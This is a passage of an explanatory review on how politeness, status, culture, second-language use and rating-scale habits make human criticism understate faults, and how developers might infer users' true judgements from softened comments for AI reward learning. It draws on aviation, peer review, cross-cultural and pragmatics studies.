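This complicates the earlier prediction that critics always soften their comments more for worse faults. A serious fault is more embarrassing to point out, but leaving it uncorrected also does more harm. When the critic would also be harmed, as a pilot would, the need to be clear can outweigh the wish to be kind. A user whose code has just deleted a file may likewise be much blunter than one who found a poem dull. If so, a correction that assumes more hidden disapproval in comments on serious faults could be badly wrong for code, even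 if it works for poetry.

An obvious weakness of the study is that pilots wrote down what they thought they would say, with time to think and no risk of a crash. The answers also cover only the first attempt at a correction, so they don't show whether a first officer would become more direct if the captain ignored a hint.

#### Does the captain understand?

In another study, Fischer and Orasanu asked 63 pilots to imagine that they had made the mistakes and to rate how effective different corrections would be. Captains rated first officers' hints as more effective than their commands. Politeness counted towards the score, however, because the researchers had defined an effective correction partly as one that maintained "a positive crew climate". The ratings therefore don't necessarily show that softened criticism works well when both people understand the situation.

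Evidence from real conversations is less encouraging. Fischer and Orasanu cite an analysis of crew talk in which captains were less likely to act on first officers' suggestions when these were indirect. They also describe the Air Florida jet that crashed into the Potomac River in 1982. The first officer mentioned the ice several times while the crew waited to take off. During the take-off, he told the captain that an engine reading didn't seem right, and the captain replied that it was. The first officer repeated his doubt, then said, "Ah, maybe it is." Fischer and Orasanu suggest his indirectness as one possible reason the captain didn't act.

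Deference can't explain every missed correction. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, a 2010 study found that captains and first officers were equally unlikely to challenge certain errors by the other pilot. One suggested reason is that the pilot at the controls was too busy to monitor a colleague. Users of an AI system could also let a fault pass without comment because they are busy, rather than deferential or polite.

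### Paid raters and their employers

Companies that pay people to evaluate AI answers can withhold work or pay, so they have power over these raters, as a captain has over a first officer. But a first officer who challenges a captain is correcting the captain's own mistake, while a rater is criticising an answer that a program wrote. That criticism threatens the employer's face only if the rater thinks the employer takes pride in the system.

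The rater's own standing with the employer probably matters more. A rater who believes that the employer wants good news might soften a complaint to seem cooperative, while one who believes that the employer is looking for faults might exaggerate a small problem to seem thorough. In the second case, the employer's power would make the comments more negative, and a developer who assumed that all raters were being kind would correct the scores in the wrong direction.

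Incentives can also reward people for being frank, as in the game Sumers and colleagues studied, or for guessing what others will say, as in the essay experiment. None of these experiments studied paid raters of AI systems, so the size and even the direction of the effect on them are unknown. A developer could test this by telling some raters that it built the system and others that a competitor did, then comparing their comments on identical answers.

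### Participants who favour the developer's work

The best evidence that power distorts opinions of technology comes from *"Yours is Better!"* (Dell, Vaidyanathan et al., 2012), which reports 450 short interviews in Bangalore. In the first experiment, an interviewer showed 200 men the same 21-second video on two identical phones and asked which looked better. She told them that one phone used "my new player". The interviewer's phone was preferred by 103 men and the other by 41, while 56 said the videos looked the same. Because the videos were identical, the 2.5 to 1 preference for her phone directly measures the bias.

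The participants were either graduate students at an elite institute or drivers of auto rickshaws, the three-wheeled taxis common in Indian cities. The interviewer was either a local Indian woman or a white foreigner, who needed a translator to speak to the drivers. Each combination had 50 participants.

| Participants | Interviewer | Preferred her phone | Preferred the other | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
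| Drivers | Foreign, with translator | 35 | 7 | 5.0 |
| Drivers | Local | 19 | 9 | 2.1 |
| Students | Foreign | 25 | 11 | 2.3 |
| Students | Local | 24 | 14 | 1.7 |

The bias was largest where the gap in status was largest, as the formula predicts, but the groups were too small to rule out chance as the cause of the differences between them. A second experiment gave clearer evidence. Dell and colleagues made one video visibly worse by reducing its resolution and halving its frame rate. When the interviewer didn't link herself to either phone, only 4 of 50 drivers preferred the worse video. When the local interviewer said it was hers, 18 did. When the foreign interviewer said so, 27 preferred it and only 19 chose the better one.

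A developer in the foreign interviewer's position would have concluded that most drivers preferred the worse product. The students were harder to sway, but 10 of 50 chose the bad video when it was the foreign interviewer's, compared with 1 of 50 when it was not attributed to anyone.

The experiment can't separate power from the other terms in the formula. The foreign interviewer was a stranger from another culture and had higher status, so both D and P were high. She also brought a translator, and facing two people may be more intimidating than facing one. The bias among the students suggests that people favour the developer's work even without a large gap in status.

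It is also unclear whether the participants were being polite. Many gave detailed reasons for preferring one of two identical videos. One student praised the interviewer's player for its "better frame rate". Dell and colleagues conclude that people seemed to sincerely believe her video was better. But we can't tell from their reasons whether they were sincere, because someone protecting the interviewer's face would also try to sound convincing. One participant asked her not to be cross if his honest opinion "wasn't the right one", which suggests he was at least aware of what she might want.

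The distinction affects how a developer should look for the error. If participants politely hid their opinion, a confidential form would reveal it. But if knowing whose phone it was changed what they saw, they would praise the bad video there too, and a signed-error audit would find no gap even though the developer had learned to prefer the worse video. To detect this error, a developer also needs judgements from people who don't know whose work they are looking at, like the 50 drivers who saw the two phones without being told that either was the interviewer's.

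## How criticism differs across cultures and languages

A developer could correct for politeness by nationality, for example by subtracting more points from Japanese comments than from German ones, only if people in each country softened their criticism by a similar, known amount. Nearly all the evidence on this comes from people criticising, disagreeing with or complaining to one another, rather than from comments on AI systems.

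Critics can differ in how often they criticise, how they word a criticism, and how they use rating scales. Suppose three readers dislike a story equally. The first says nothing, and the second writes "maybe the ending could be a little clearer". The third writes that the ending fails, but gives the story 5 out of 10 because she rarely uses low numbers. Lowering the scores inferred from comments to correct for polite wording would help only with the second reader.

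### Japanese and American speakers

In 1989, the linguists Beebe and Takahashi tested the common view that Japanese speakers are indirect and Americans are direct by comparing how Americans and Japanese learners of English disagreed with people of different status. According to *A Cross-Cultural Study of Indirectness* (Spees, 1994), they found that the Japanese speakers were indirect with people of higher status but more direct with people of lower status. *How University EFL Learners Disagree via Flip Videos* (Hao and Huntley, 2025) adds that both groups mixed positive remarks with criticism, but that the Americans disagreed explicitly while the Japanese learners asked repeated questions. A system that infers reward from criticism could easily mistake a question such as "Did you mean the ending to be sudden?" for interest.

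In *Refusals*, Henstock found a similar pattern when people turned down requests. Japanese speakers were deferential to people of higher status but used blunt, friendly language with equals and juniors.

Spees held status constant by asking 30 American and 30 Japanese women, all students in Hawaii, about situations involving a friend or neighbour of equal status. The women wrote exactly what they would say in two requests and two complaints, each group in its own language, and Spees scored the answers on a 13-point scale of indirectness. On average, the Japanese students were more direct than the Americans in three of the four situations. The exception was a complaint to a friend about unwashed dishes, where some Japanese students suggested taking turns to clean up.

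The result depends partly on the scale. When Spees used only three levels of directness, the difference was clear only for requests to a neighbour. She also doubts that the Japanese and English phrases at each point of the longer scale are equally indirect. Still, the study does not support the idea that Japanese speakers are always the more indirect group.

Users may treat a chatbot as an equal or a servant rather than as a superior, so a developer who measured how Japanese employees soften criticism of their managers and applied that correction to comments on a chatbot could mark down sincere praise.

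### Japanese students reviewing each other's essays

Kim (2023), in *Sorry, I don't good English*, shows why the frequency and wording of criticism should be measured separately. Nineteen first-year students at a Japanese university reviewed classmates' English essays twice, once face to face and once under pseudonyms. They could write in English or Japanese and produced 270 comments.

| | Face to face | Anonymous |
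|---|---|---|
| Number of comments | 102 | 168 |
| Praise | 38% | 17% |
| Suggestions and criticism | 61% | 82% |
| Negative comments that were blunt | 5% | 5% |

Anonymity made negative comments more common but no blunter. A developer who collected anonymous comments from these students would hear about more faults, but would still have to interpret softened wording. Anonymity may not explain the whole increase, because students who met face to face could also criticise the essay aloud.

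Kim counted every suggestion and every question as softened, including "You should use different words" and a bare question mark, so the 95% figure would be lower under a stricter definition of softening. The study also included no students from other countries, so it can't show that Japanese students soften criticism more than others do.

Some of the comments greatly understated the fault. One student wrote that a classmate "sometimes forgot" commas when the classmate had left out most of them. Another told a writer whose essay was on the wrong subject, "Perhaps, I think topic is incorrect." A system that took "sometimes" and "perhaps" literally would record a small fault in the first essay and an uncertain one in the second.

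### One note, three countries

Countries might also differ in how well people recognise softened criticism. This affects developers who hire people to label comments, because labellers in one country might take a polite complaint more literally than labellers in another.

Sanchez-Burks, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Conversing Across Cultures* with a note from an earlier American experiment. The note's writer had to tell a partner about the partner's poor performance ratings, which averaged 3.14 out of 9. The writer praised three strengths, described the other areas as "not as strong" and some as poor, and ended with "Good job!" The researchers chose this note because it was among the most indirect 5% in that experiment.

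They gave the note to 161 business students in the United States, China and South Korea, translated where necessary, and asked them to reconstruct the original ratings. Some students believed the note came from an employee's evaluation, while others believed it was from one friend telling another the results of a personality test. The table shows the students' average estimates.

| Readers | Work evaluation | Friend's personality test |
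|---|---|---|
| American | 6.24 | 5.86 |
| Chinese | 6.44 | 6.38 |
| Korean | 6.00 | 6.26 |

All six groups overestimated the ratings by about 3 points, and the averages of any two groups differed by less than 0.6. For this note, subtracting 3 points from everyone's estimate would have removed most of the error, and correcting for each country separately would have helped little more.

But this was a single, unusually indirect note written by an American. Sanchez-Burks and colleagues point out that expressions such as "frankly" and "good job" may have changed meaning in translation. If so, the Chinese and Korean readers had a harder task, which could have hidden any greater skill they had at reading indirect messages.

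The American readers made larger errors when they thought the note came from work. The researchers had predicted this because they believe American culture, influenced by Calvinist Protestantism, discourages attention to personal feelings at work. This experiment is weak evidence, because a direct test of whether setting mattered more in some countries than in others was inconclusive. In their other three studies, which asked people how indirect they were, East Asians and Americans differed more in how they dealt with colleagues than in how they dealt with other acquaintances. So even if a national difference is real, a correction based on office feedback may be wrong for comments on a poem.

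### When people use the scale differently

A developer who wants to measure softening needs private ratings to compare with the comments, and people may use the same rating scale in different ways. Survey researchers call these habits response styles. Someone with an extreme style favours the ends of the scale, someone with a middling style favours the centre, and someone with an agreeing style tends to say yes to whatever the form states. On a scale from 0 to 10, a simple model of all three is

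r = 5 + b(v − 5) + a

Here *v* is the person's opinion and *r* is the number they write down. A tendency to choose middle ratings makes *b* less than 1, and a tendency to choose extreme ratings makes it greater than 1. A tendency to agree makes *a* positive when a high number means agreement with a favourable statement.

Suppose two critics both think a story deserves 2 out of 10, and the system infers 6 from each of their comments. The true overestimate is 4 points for both. But one critic has a middling style (b = 0.5) and writes 3.5 on the private form, so the audit finds an overestimate of 2.5 points. The other has an extreme style (b = 1.5) and writes 0.5, so the audit finds an overestimate of 5.5. If the first style were more common in one country and the second in another, the developer would conclude that people in the second country were much more polite, although both critics softened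 their comments equally.

Honest praise causes the opposite problem. If both critics think another story deserves an 8 and the system correctly infers this, the critic with the middling style, who writes 6.5, seems to have exaggerated the story's faults by 1.5 points.

Response styles also make it harder to interpret the experiment with the translated note. The average estimates were above 5, the middle of the scale, and the correct answer was below it. If readers in one country tended to choose numbers near the middle, their estimates would have been closer to 5, and they would have seemed better at spotting the hidden criticism than they were.

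A developer can detect an agreeing style by asking people, in separate parts of a form, whether they agree that "the ending was clear" and that "the ending was confusing". Anyone who agrees with both is probably not reporting an opinion about the ending. To detect the other two styles, favouring the middle or the ends of a scale, the developer can have people from every group rate the same few stories. Asking which of two stories is better avoids the problem, because these two styles don't change which story a person prefers.

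### Criticising in a second language

Many people write to AI systems in a language they learned at school. They may lack the words to soften a criticism, or they may carry over habits from their first language.

In *"I'm not agree with you." ESL Learners' Expressions of Disagreement*, Kreutel (2007) compared 27 learners of English from ten countries with 27 Americans, all students at the same American university. They read descriptions of ten situations in which they might disagree with someone and wrote what they would say. The learners said nothing or simply agreed in 19.9% of their answers, compared with 11.9% for the Americans.

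When the learners did disagree, they were blunter. Kreutel counted softening features, such as hedges and explanations, and blunt ones, such as a bare "no". By her totals, the learners used about 0.9 softening features per disagreement, compared with 1.4 for the Americans. The learners also used nearly twice as many blunt features.

A system would miss the disagreements the learners don't voice and probably overestimate the strength of those they state bluntly. A single correction for second-language writers can't fix both errors, because subtracting points from their comments would make the overestimates worse.

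A single word can change how strong a disagreement sounds. Jung (2008), in *Discourse Markers in Cross-Cultural Conversation*, describes a Korean student whose American friend suggested that he might find a job at a pharmaceutical company. The student began his reply with a bare "But" and said that academia was still a much better place to find work in his field. In Jung's recordings, Americans tended to open such disagreements with "well", which warns the listener of something unwelcome, while the learners of English never did. The student may have disagreed no more strongly than an American who said "well".

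Kim's findings seem to contradict Kreutel's, because Kim's students softened their English comments almost as consistently as their Japanese ones. Kim counted 6 blunt comments among their 94 negative comments in English, and 4 among 97 in Japanese. Kim also noticed no link between softening and skill in English. The findings may differ because Kim's students could switch to Japanese when their English wasn't good enough, had half an hour per essay, and were criticising classmates' work rather than disagreeing in an imagined conversation.

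The students softened their comments differently in each language. In English, they added "I think" to 23 of 30 suggestions. In Japanese, they used the equivalent verb in only 8 of 49, and more often chose *kamo shirenai* (roughly "maybe"). They also used "think" or its equivalent in about a third of their praise. A system that deducted points for "I think" would therefore mark down their English comments more than their Japanese ones, and would also penalise compliments.

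Strong words can be just as hard to interpret. Hao and Huntley asked 16 Japanese students to record videos in English disagreeing with a classmate's opinion. They judged 13 of the videos to be softened, yet almost all contained words they classed as emphatic. Their list included "more" and "just", which often add no force, so the count is probably too high. Still, the finding is a reason to be cautious about methods that treat every "very" from a learner as a sign of strong feeling.

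Limited English can make a whole group look blunt. Reinbold, in *Directness of Japanese Speakers of English in Request Forms*, cites four studies in which Japanese speakers using English were sometimes more direct than Americans, and asks whether low proficiency was the reason. Low proficiency can't fully explain the directness, because Spees found the same tendency when Japanese students wrote in Japanese.

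### Theories and rankings of national styles

According to Stella Ting-Toomey's face negotiation theory, first proposed in 1985, people everywhere care about face, but whose face they give more weight to depends on their culture. In individualistic cultures, such as that of the United States, they give more weight to their own, and in collectivist cultures, such as that of Japan, they give more weight to other people's. The theory also predicts that people take more care with superiors in cultures that accept large differences in power.

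The prediction about superiors fits the evidence better than the one about collectivism. Beebe and Takahashi's Japanese speakers adjusted their directness to the listener's status, as the theory suggests. But Spees's Japanese students were mostly no more indirect than the Americans when they complained to equals, which is evidence against the idea that concern for other people's face makes Japanese speakers generally indirect.

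Critics object that such broad contrasts ignore the situation. Jung reports that Beebe and Takahashi considered it too simple and risky to sort cultures into direct and indirect. Spees complains that claims about Japanese indirectness rest mostly on casual observation. Even Ting-Toomey's theory allows for differences within a country, because it distinguishes people who see themselves as independent from those who define themselves through their relationships. So a developer who accepts the theory still shouldn't use it to assign one number to everyone in Japan.

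Popular rankings of national directness are even less suitable for this purpose. A discussion in GLOBIS Insights, a business publication, describes the Germans and Dutch as welcoming direct negative feedback. Even if that is true, people who welcome criticism may still write gently to a stranger. A ranking also gives only an order. If Germans are more direct than Americans, their comments might differ by 0.2 points or by 3, which would require very different corrections.

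A better test would have German and American critics rate the same stories in private, then write comments to the authors in their native language. The developer could compare how far each group's comments overstated its ratings. If some of the Germans wrote in English, the developer could also tell whether any bluntness came from their attitude to criticism or from their command of English.

### Why one discount per country fails

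Suppose two Japanese critics both write, "I think it might be better if the ending were a little clearer." Aya is writing to her manager about a story she privately rates 3 out of 10. Kenji, who hedges nearly everything he writes, is writing to a friend whose story he privately rates 6. The system infers a rating of 6 from both comments, which is 3 points too high for Aya and correct for Kenji.

If these two were typical, the system's scores for Japanese comments would be 1.5 points too high on average. Subtracting 1.5 from each score would bring the average error to zero, but the system would still be 1.5 points too high for Aya and would now be 1.5 too low for Kenji. It would also still treat the two stories as equally good.

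The effect of familiarity can be as hard to predict as that of status. *Disagreement Speech Acts*, a study of 32 Japanese learners of English in New Zealand, found that they could be quite direct with a native speaker they didn't know well and tended to be less direct with someone they did. Brown and Levinson's formula predicts the opposite, with more softening for strangers. A correction for softening based on how these learners spoke to people they knew well would have been too large for their comments to people they knew less well.

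Individual differences can easily outweigh national ones. Suppose politeness inflates comments by an average of 1 point more in one country than in another, and inflation varies between people within each country with a standard deviation of 2 points. If half the comments came from each country, nationality would explain only about 6% of the variation in inflation. Correcting exactly for each country's average inflation would reduce the standard deviation of the errors from 2.06 points to 2.00.

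Correcting for nationality could still be worthwhile when a developer compares averages across countries. Differences between individuals largely cancel out over thousands of comments, but a 1-point difference between countries doesn't, and it could make a feature look more popular in the country with gentler critics. The developer would need to measure that difference on the same kind of comment, from people in the same kind of relationship to the author, or they could mistake a difference in setting for a difference in nationality.

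### Translated criticism

Translating all comments into English and scoring them with a model trained mostly on English can hide criticism that is clear in the original. In Japanese, *chotto* means "a little", but a speaker can turn down an invitation by saying "*gorufu wa chotto...*" ("golf is a little...") and leaving the sentence unfinished. A reader could criticise a story in the same way by writing "the ending is a little...", and a model that hasn't learned the convention might detect no opinion in it.

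Suggestions cause a different problem because their wording can look like praise. Kim's students often used *hō ga ii*, which means "it would be better to" and contains the ordinary word for "good". A program that scores a translation by adding up the sentiment of its words could count "better" as praise. The sentence "maybe it would be better to add a topic sentence" would then score above zero, even though the student was pointing out that the essay didn't have one.

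Translation can also make comments sound harsher. Japanese has several forms of command that differ in politeness, and an English translation may turn them all into the same blunt instruction. One of Kim's students wrote *shugo o ireru*, literally "put in a subject", using a plain statement form that is common in manuals. The form sounds impersonal in Japanese, but an English reader could read "Put in a subject" as impatient.

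These examples show how errors could arise, but not how common they are. In the 2026 test on Amazon reviews described earlier, the models read the Japanese reviews in the original language, so the test doesn't show what errors translation would add. A developer could measure this by scoring each comment before and after translation and comparing the two scores with the writer's private rating.

Multilingual models may respond to politeness differently in different languages. In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) sent five language models prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish at five levels of politeness and rudeness. Polite prompts improved the answers by up to 11%, but the best style depended on the language: courteous or direct in English, deferential and indirect in Hindi, and assertive in Spanish.

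The experiment measured the quality of the models' answers, not how well they understood criticism. But if polite users get better answers in some languages, some of the extra warmth in their comments may be deserved. A correction for politeness that removed all of that warmth would then underestimate their approval.

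## Inferring the judgement behind polite wording

For each comment, a system could consider which opinions and motives would have led the critic to choose those words over others, rather than subtract a fixed number of points for politeness. A pragmatic listener reasons this way, much as doctors do when they read "good" in a trainee's report as a sign of weakness.

For a comment *c* and a private judgement *v*, a pragmatic listener calculates

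P(v | c) ∝ P(v) · Σ P(g) · P(c | v, g)

where the sum runs over the goals, *g*, that the critic might have. P(v) is how common each judgement is before anyone comments, P(g) is how likely each goal is, and P(c | v, g) is the chance that a critic with that opinion and that goal would write the comment. The last term is the hard part, because it requires a model of how people choose their words. Cognitive scientists have built such models, but have tested them mainly on how people think a character in a short scenario would speak.

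### What the speaker could have said

Most of these models belong to the rational speech act framework, in which listeners interpret words by reasoning about how speakers choose them. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) explains it with a speaker who has one word to pick out one object from a blue square, a blue circle and a green square.

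A literal listener who hears "blue" gives each blue object a probability of 0.5, while "circle" identifies the blue circle with certainty. Suppose a speaker chooses words in proportion to the probability that the literal listener picks the right object. If she means the blue circle, she says "circle" two thirds of the time and "blue" one third. If she means the blue square, she says "blue" and "square" half the time each, because both words give it a probability of 0.5. A pragmatic listener knows that she says "blue" more often for the square than for the circle, so on hearing "blue" he gives the blue square a probability of 0.6.

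Faint praise works in a similar way. Someone who loved a story could easily have said so, so "it was fine" is evidence that they didn't love it. But the basic model assumes speakers want only to be understood, so it can't explain why a critic who hated the story would call it fine.

### Adding kindness to the model

Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020) added other motives in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*. In their running example, Bob recites a poem and asks Ann how good it was. Ann privately rates it from 0 to 3 hearts. She has eight possible remarks: "It was" or "It wasn't", followed by "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing".

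The model starts with a literal listener, who takes each remark at face value. To find out what the remarks literally mean, the researchers asked 51 people which remarks fitted which ratings. "Good" fitted two and three hearts, while "not terrible" fitted those ratings and, to some extent, one heart.

The next layer is a speaker who chooses a remark, *w*, by predicting its effect on the literal listener. If her true rating is *s*, the value of the remark to her is

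U(w) = φ · ln P(s | w) + (1 − φ) · E[V | w] − C(w)

The first term rewards information and is highest when the listener is sure to infer the true rating. The second rewards kindness and is the average number of hearts the listener will think the poem deserves. C(w) is a small penalty for longer remarks. A speaker with φ = 1 cares only about informing Bob, and one with φ = 0 cares only about pleasing him.

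The table shows how this works when Ann privately gives the poem 0 hearts. The listener's probabilities are invented, and the calculation leaves out the cost.

| Remark | Chance that Bob infers 0 hearts | Average hearts Bob infers | Value at φ = 0.9 | Value at φ = 0.38 | Value at φ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was terrible" | 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.08 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| "It wasn't terrible" | 0.05 | 2.00 | −2.50 | 0.10 | 1.50 |
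| "It was amazing" | 0.01 | 2.87 | −3.86 | 0.03 | 2.12 |

Ann says "terrible" if she is frank and "amazing" if she is kind. "It wasn't terrible" has the highest value only if φ is between about 0.35 and 0.40, so she would rarely choose it if she were simply trading off truth against kindness.

The pragmatic listener tries to infer both the rating and φ. If Ann says "amazing", the poem may deserve three hearts, or she may just be kind. A purely kind speaker would say "amazing" about any poem, so the word would tell the listener nothing about quality. "Terrible" is easier to interpret, because kindness can't explain it. "Not bad" could be an honest description of a two-heart poem or a kind description of a poem that deserved no hearts.

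At the top is a speaker who knows that Bob will wonder whether she is just being nice. She therefore has a third goal, self-presentation, which is to give Bob a particular impression of her motives. In Brown and Levinson's terms, she is protecting her own face as well as his. Her full utility is

U(w) = ω_inf · ln P(s | w) + ω_soc · E[V | w] + ω_pres · ln P(φ | w) − C(w)

All the probabilities now describe the pragmatic listener. The weights ω are how much the speaker cares about informing Bob, pleasing him and managing his view of her, and φ is the mixture of honesty and kindness she wants him to see. She chooses each remark with probability proportional to exp(α · U), where U is the remark's utility and a higher α makes her pick the best remark more reliably.

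This third goal gives Ann a reason to say "It wasn't terrible." The phrase avoids both a cruel truth and an obvious lie, so Bob can conclude that she was trying to be honest and kind. A speaker who wants to seem only kind gushes instead, while one who wants to seem only honest criticizes bluntly, because kindness can't explain blunt criticism. In this model, the second speaker should be more negative than someone who is simply being honest.

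### The experiment with hearts

To test the model, Yoon and colleagues gave 202 people in the United States short scenarios like Ann and Bob's. Each scenario included Ann's rating of Bob's work and her goal, which was to give accurate feedback, to make him feel good, or both. Participants chose what she would most likely say. Each person saw all 12 combinations of rating and goal.

When the work was bad, people chose remarks such as "It wasn't terrible" more often if Ann wanted to be both informative and kind than if she had only one of those goals. The difference was clear when compared with wanting only to be informative. It was smaller when compared with wanting only to be kind, and the range of plausible values came close to zero.

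The researchers then compared versions of the model with different goals.

| Goals in the model | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Information, kindness and self-presentation | 0.97 |
| Information and self-presentation | 0.96 |
| Information and kindness | 0.92 |
| Information only | 0.83 |
| Kindness only | 0.22 |

These figures make the weaker versions look better than they are. People almost never chose some remarks, such as "amazing" when Ann hated a poem and wanted to be honest, and predicting each of these near-zeros improves a model's fit. Yoon and colleagues therefore also compared how probable each version made the data, with a penalty for flexibility. By that measure, the full model was at least 50,000 times better than the next best. It was also the only version that predicted a strong preference for "wasn't terrible" and "wasn't bad" when Ann had both goals and the work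 deserved no hearts. A developer who checks only the overall fit could therefore accept a model that fails on comments about bad work.

In the fitted model, a speaker trying to be both informative and kind gave self-presentation a weight of 0.54, information 0.36 and kindness 0.11. If those weights are right, much apparent concern for the hearer is concern for the speaker's own image, and that motive could persist when the hearer is a chatbot. But kindness and self-presentation often favour the same remarks, so the data may not separate them well.

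The experiment is also limited as evidence for reward inference because participants predicted what an imaginary Ann would say and didn't criticise anyone themselves. A plausible model can also easily be wrong. In an earlier version, *I won't lie, it wasn't amazing* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2017), the researchers initially predicted that a speaker with both goals would favour "It wasn't amazing", but participants favoured "It wasn't terrible". A system relying on those predictions would have misjudged both phrases. The researchers developed the 2020 model through several such attempts, but they fixed its final form and their analysis before collecting the data.

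### From the words back to the judgement

So far the model predicts words from opinions, but reward inference requires estimating opinions from words. This example uses invented probabilities that each of two kinds of critic would say "It wasn't terrible" about work they privately rate from 0 to 3 hearts.

| Critic | 0 hearts | 1 heart | 2 hearts | 3 hearts | Average rating behind the remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
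| Polite | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.68 |
| Blunter | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.62 |

Suppose all four ratings are equally common. The polite critic's probabilities of saying "It wasn't terrible" at each rating add up to 0.82. Dividing each probability by that total gives the chance of each rating once she has said it: 0.49 for zero hearts, 0.37 for one, 0.12 for two and 0.02 for three. The average rating is then 0.68 hearts.

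Yoon and colleagues give 1.5 hearts as the literal listener's average for "not terrible". A system relying on the literal reading would therefore overestimate the polite critic's approval by about 0.8 hearts. The overestimate may be larger, because the word meanings they describe imply a literal average of about 2.

For the blunter critic, the average is 1.62 hearts, slightly above the literal reading. If the system assumes that everyone is polite, it will infer 0.68 and make the opposite error, underestimating her approval by 0.94 hearts. It might then discard an ending that a reader thought was decent, or keep changing a style she was happy with.

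The system can allow for both polite and blunter critics. If half of all critics are polite, "It wasn't terrible" raises the chance that this one is polite to 69%, because polite critics say it more often. The best estimate is then 0.98 hearts. The system can also use the critic's earlier comments. If blunter critics call a story "terrible" eight times as often as polite ones, and this critic has said it of another story, the chance that she is polite falls to 22% and the estimate rises to 1.4 hearts.

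The estimate also depends on how good the work usually is. If 10% of stories deserve 0 hearts, 20% deserve 1, 40% deserve 2 and 30% deserve 3, the estimate from the polite critic's remark rises from 0.68 hearts to 1.08. As a system improves, its developer should therefore interpret the same polite phrase more favourably, or the estimates will be too low.

A reader who corrects for Ann's self-presentation reasons one step further than the model's pragmatic listener, who doesn't realise that she is managing his impression of her. Yoon and colleagues suspect that people take this extra step only in very special relationships. A developer may not have to model this step, because a count of how often critics use each phrase at each private rating already includes the effects of all their motives.

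#### Do people read politeness this way?

*Talking with tact* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier experiment that tested listeners' inferences directly. In it, 35 people read what a speaker said about someone's cake and whether the speaker was trying to be honest, nice or mean. They then estimated how many hearts out of five the speaker really thought the cake deserved.

When Bob said something positive, people inferred a clearly lower rating if he was trying to be nice than if he was trying to be honest, but when he said "bad", they inferred about the same low rating in both cases. A correction for politeness should therefore discount a kind critic's praise much more than their criticism. The fitted model explained 97% of the variance in the average estimates for the honest and nice speakers. It did worse with the mean speaker, because people took "amazing" from him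 as sarcasm, which the model could not represent.

The participants had an easier task than a developer does because the researchers told them Bob's motive. Bob was also fictional, so the experiment shows that the model matches how people interpret polite remarks, not that their interpretations are correct. The essay experiment by Benoît and colleagues is better evidence of accuracy because it used real, hidden grades. The right weights may also vary by culture. *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication* (2025) examines this possibility by comparing British and American English speakers.

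### Which mistake costs more?

A developer who can't tell polite critics from blunt ones might want to know whether it is safer to assume politeness or bluntness. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) studies a similar choice for robots that learn from demonstrations. The robot can assume that a person is "literal" and simply does the task well, or "pedagogic" and acts so that the robot will learn, for example by walking across the grass to show that walking there is allowed.

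They proved that expecting teaching from a literal person is never better than taking a teacher literally. If U(human, robot) is how well the pair does,

U(teacher, expects teacher) ≥ U(teacher, expects literal) ≥ U(literal, expects literal) ≥ U(literal, expects teacher)

A robot does best when it is right about whether a person is teaching or being literal. Literal people therefore do at least as well with a robot that assumes people are literal as with one that assumes they are teaching. By definition, teachers do at least as well as literal people with a robot that assumes people are literal. So mistaking a literal person for a teacher can't turn out better than mistaking a teacher for a literal person.

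The proof doesn't apply to politeness, because a polite critic often changes her words in ways that mislead a literal learner, whereas a teacher's changes to her behaviour help one. The middle inequality can then fail, and the other two aren't enough to determine which mistake is worse.

In the invented example, treating every critic as blunt does more harm than treating every critic as polite if more than about 31% of critics are polite, and less harm if fewer are. The threshold is below 50% because either mistake shifts the estimate by 0.94 hearts, but a polite critic says "It wasn't terrible" 2.2 times as often as a blunter one. The threshold would be different for other phrases.

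Simulations in *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024) also suggest that the literal assumption isn't always the best choice. Artificial learners that ignored pragmatics struggled to learn a language from speakers who relied on it, while learners with a model of the speaker did much better. However, those speakers left things out to be brief, so the simulations didn't test omissions made out of kindness.

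#### Why a better model of people can still mislead

Milli and Dragan also tested their result on demonstrations by 60 people, who moved around a grid where each of three tile colours could be safe or dangerous. As the proof predicts, the robot learned less from literal people when it assumed they were teaching than it learned from teachers when it took them literally. More surprisingly, even when people were trying to teach, a robot that took them literally did at least as well as one that expected teaching.

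One reason was that people varied. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of the people asked to teach. When the researchers simulated that mixture, the accuracy of the robot that used the teaching model dropped to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This explained only part of the gap, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways. The same is probably true of critics, since no formula for politeness will describe everyone who writes "it wasn't terrible".

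A model that predicts people's behaviour better can be worse at inferring its cause, as an example from Milli and Dragan shows. To adapt their numbers to comments, suppose readers privately like three stories and dislike six. They call two of the stories they like "great" and the other "fine". They call two of the stories they dislike "fine" and the other four "poor".

One model correctly assumes that readers call a third of the stories they dislike "fine" and two thirds "poor". A second model swaps these fractions, so it predicts the comments less well. But if both models assume that readers like half of all stories, the first infers a 50% chance that a reader disliked a story they called "fine", while the second infers a 67% chance. The second figure is right, because readers disliked two of the three stories they called "fine".

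The worse model does better here only because its error cancels out another one. Readers disliked two thirds of the stories, not half. With that figure corrected, the first model also gives 67%, and the second overshoots to 80%. So a developer who carefully models how critics phrase things also needs to know how often they are dissatisfied. If a system guesses this share wrongly, improving its model of politeness could make its results less accurate.

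### Language models that speak politely

The model in the hearts experiment covers only eight remarks, but users can write anything. A language model could interpret other remarks if it has learned from its training text how people with different opinions express themselves. However, much of the research tests whether models can produce polite speech, which is a different skill from inferring what a polite speaker thinks.

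Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, gave language models the hearts experiment. The correlation between the models' choices and people's was 0.75 for GPT-4o, 0.41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and close to zero for the smallest models. Like people, one of the best-fitting models preferred "It wasn't terrible" for bad work when the speaker wanted to be both honest and kind. These models are now well out of date, so the scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do.

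The researchers then let people and three of the models reply in their own words. Human judges preferred the model's reply to the person's in 66% of trials. Because the judges were choosing the reply they liked more, not working out what its writer thought of the performance, this result doesn't show that the models understood politeness better.

Only 35 of the 1,248 free replies that people and models wrote used a negated phrase like "wasn't terrible". A system that handles such phrases perfectly would therefore still need another way to interpret nearly all softened criticism.

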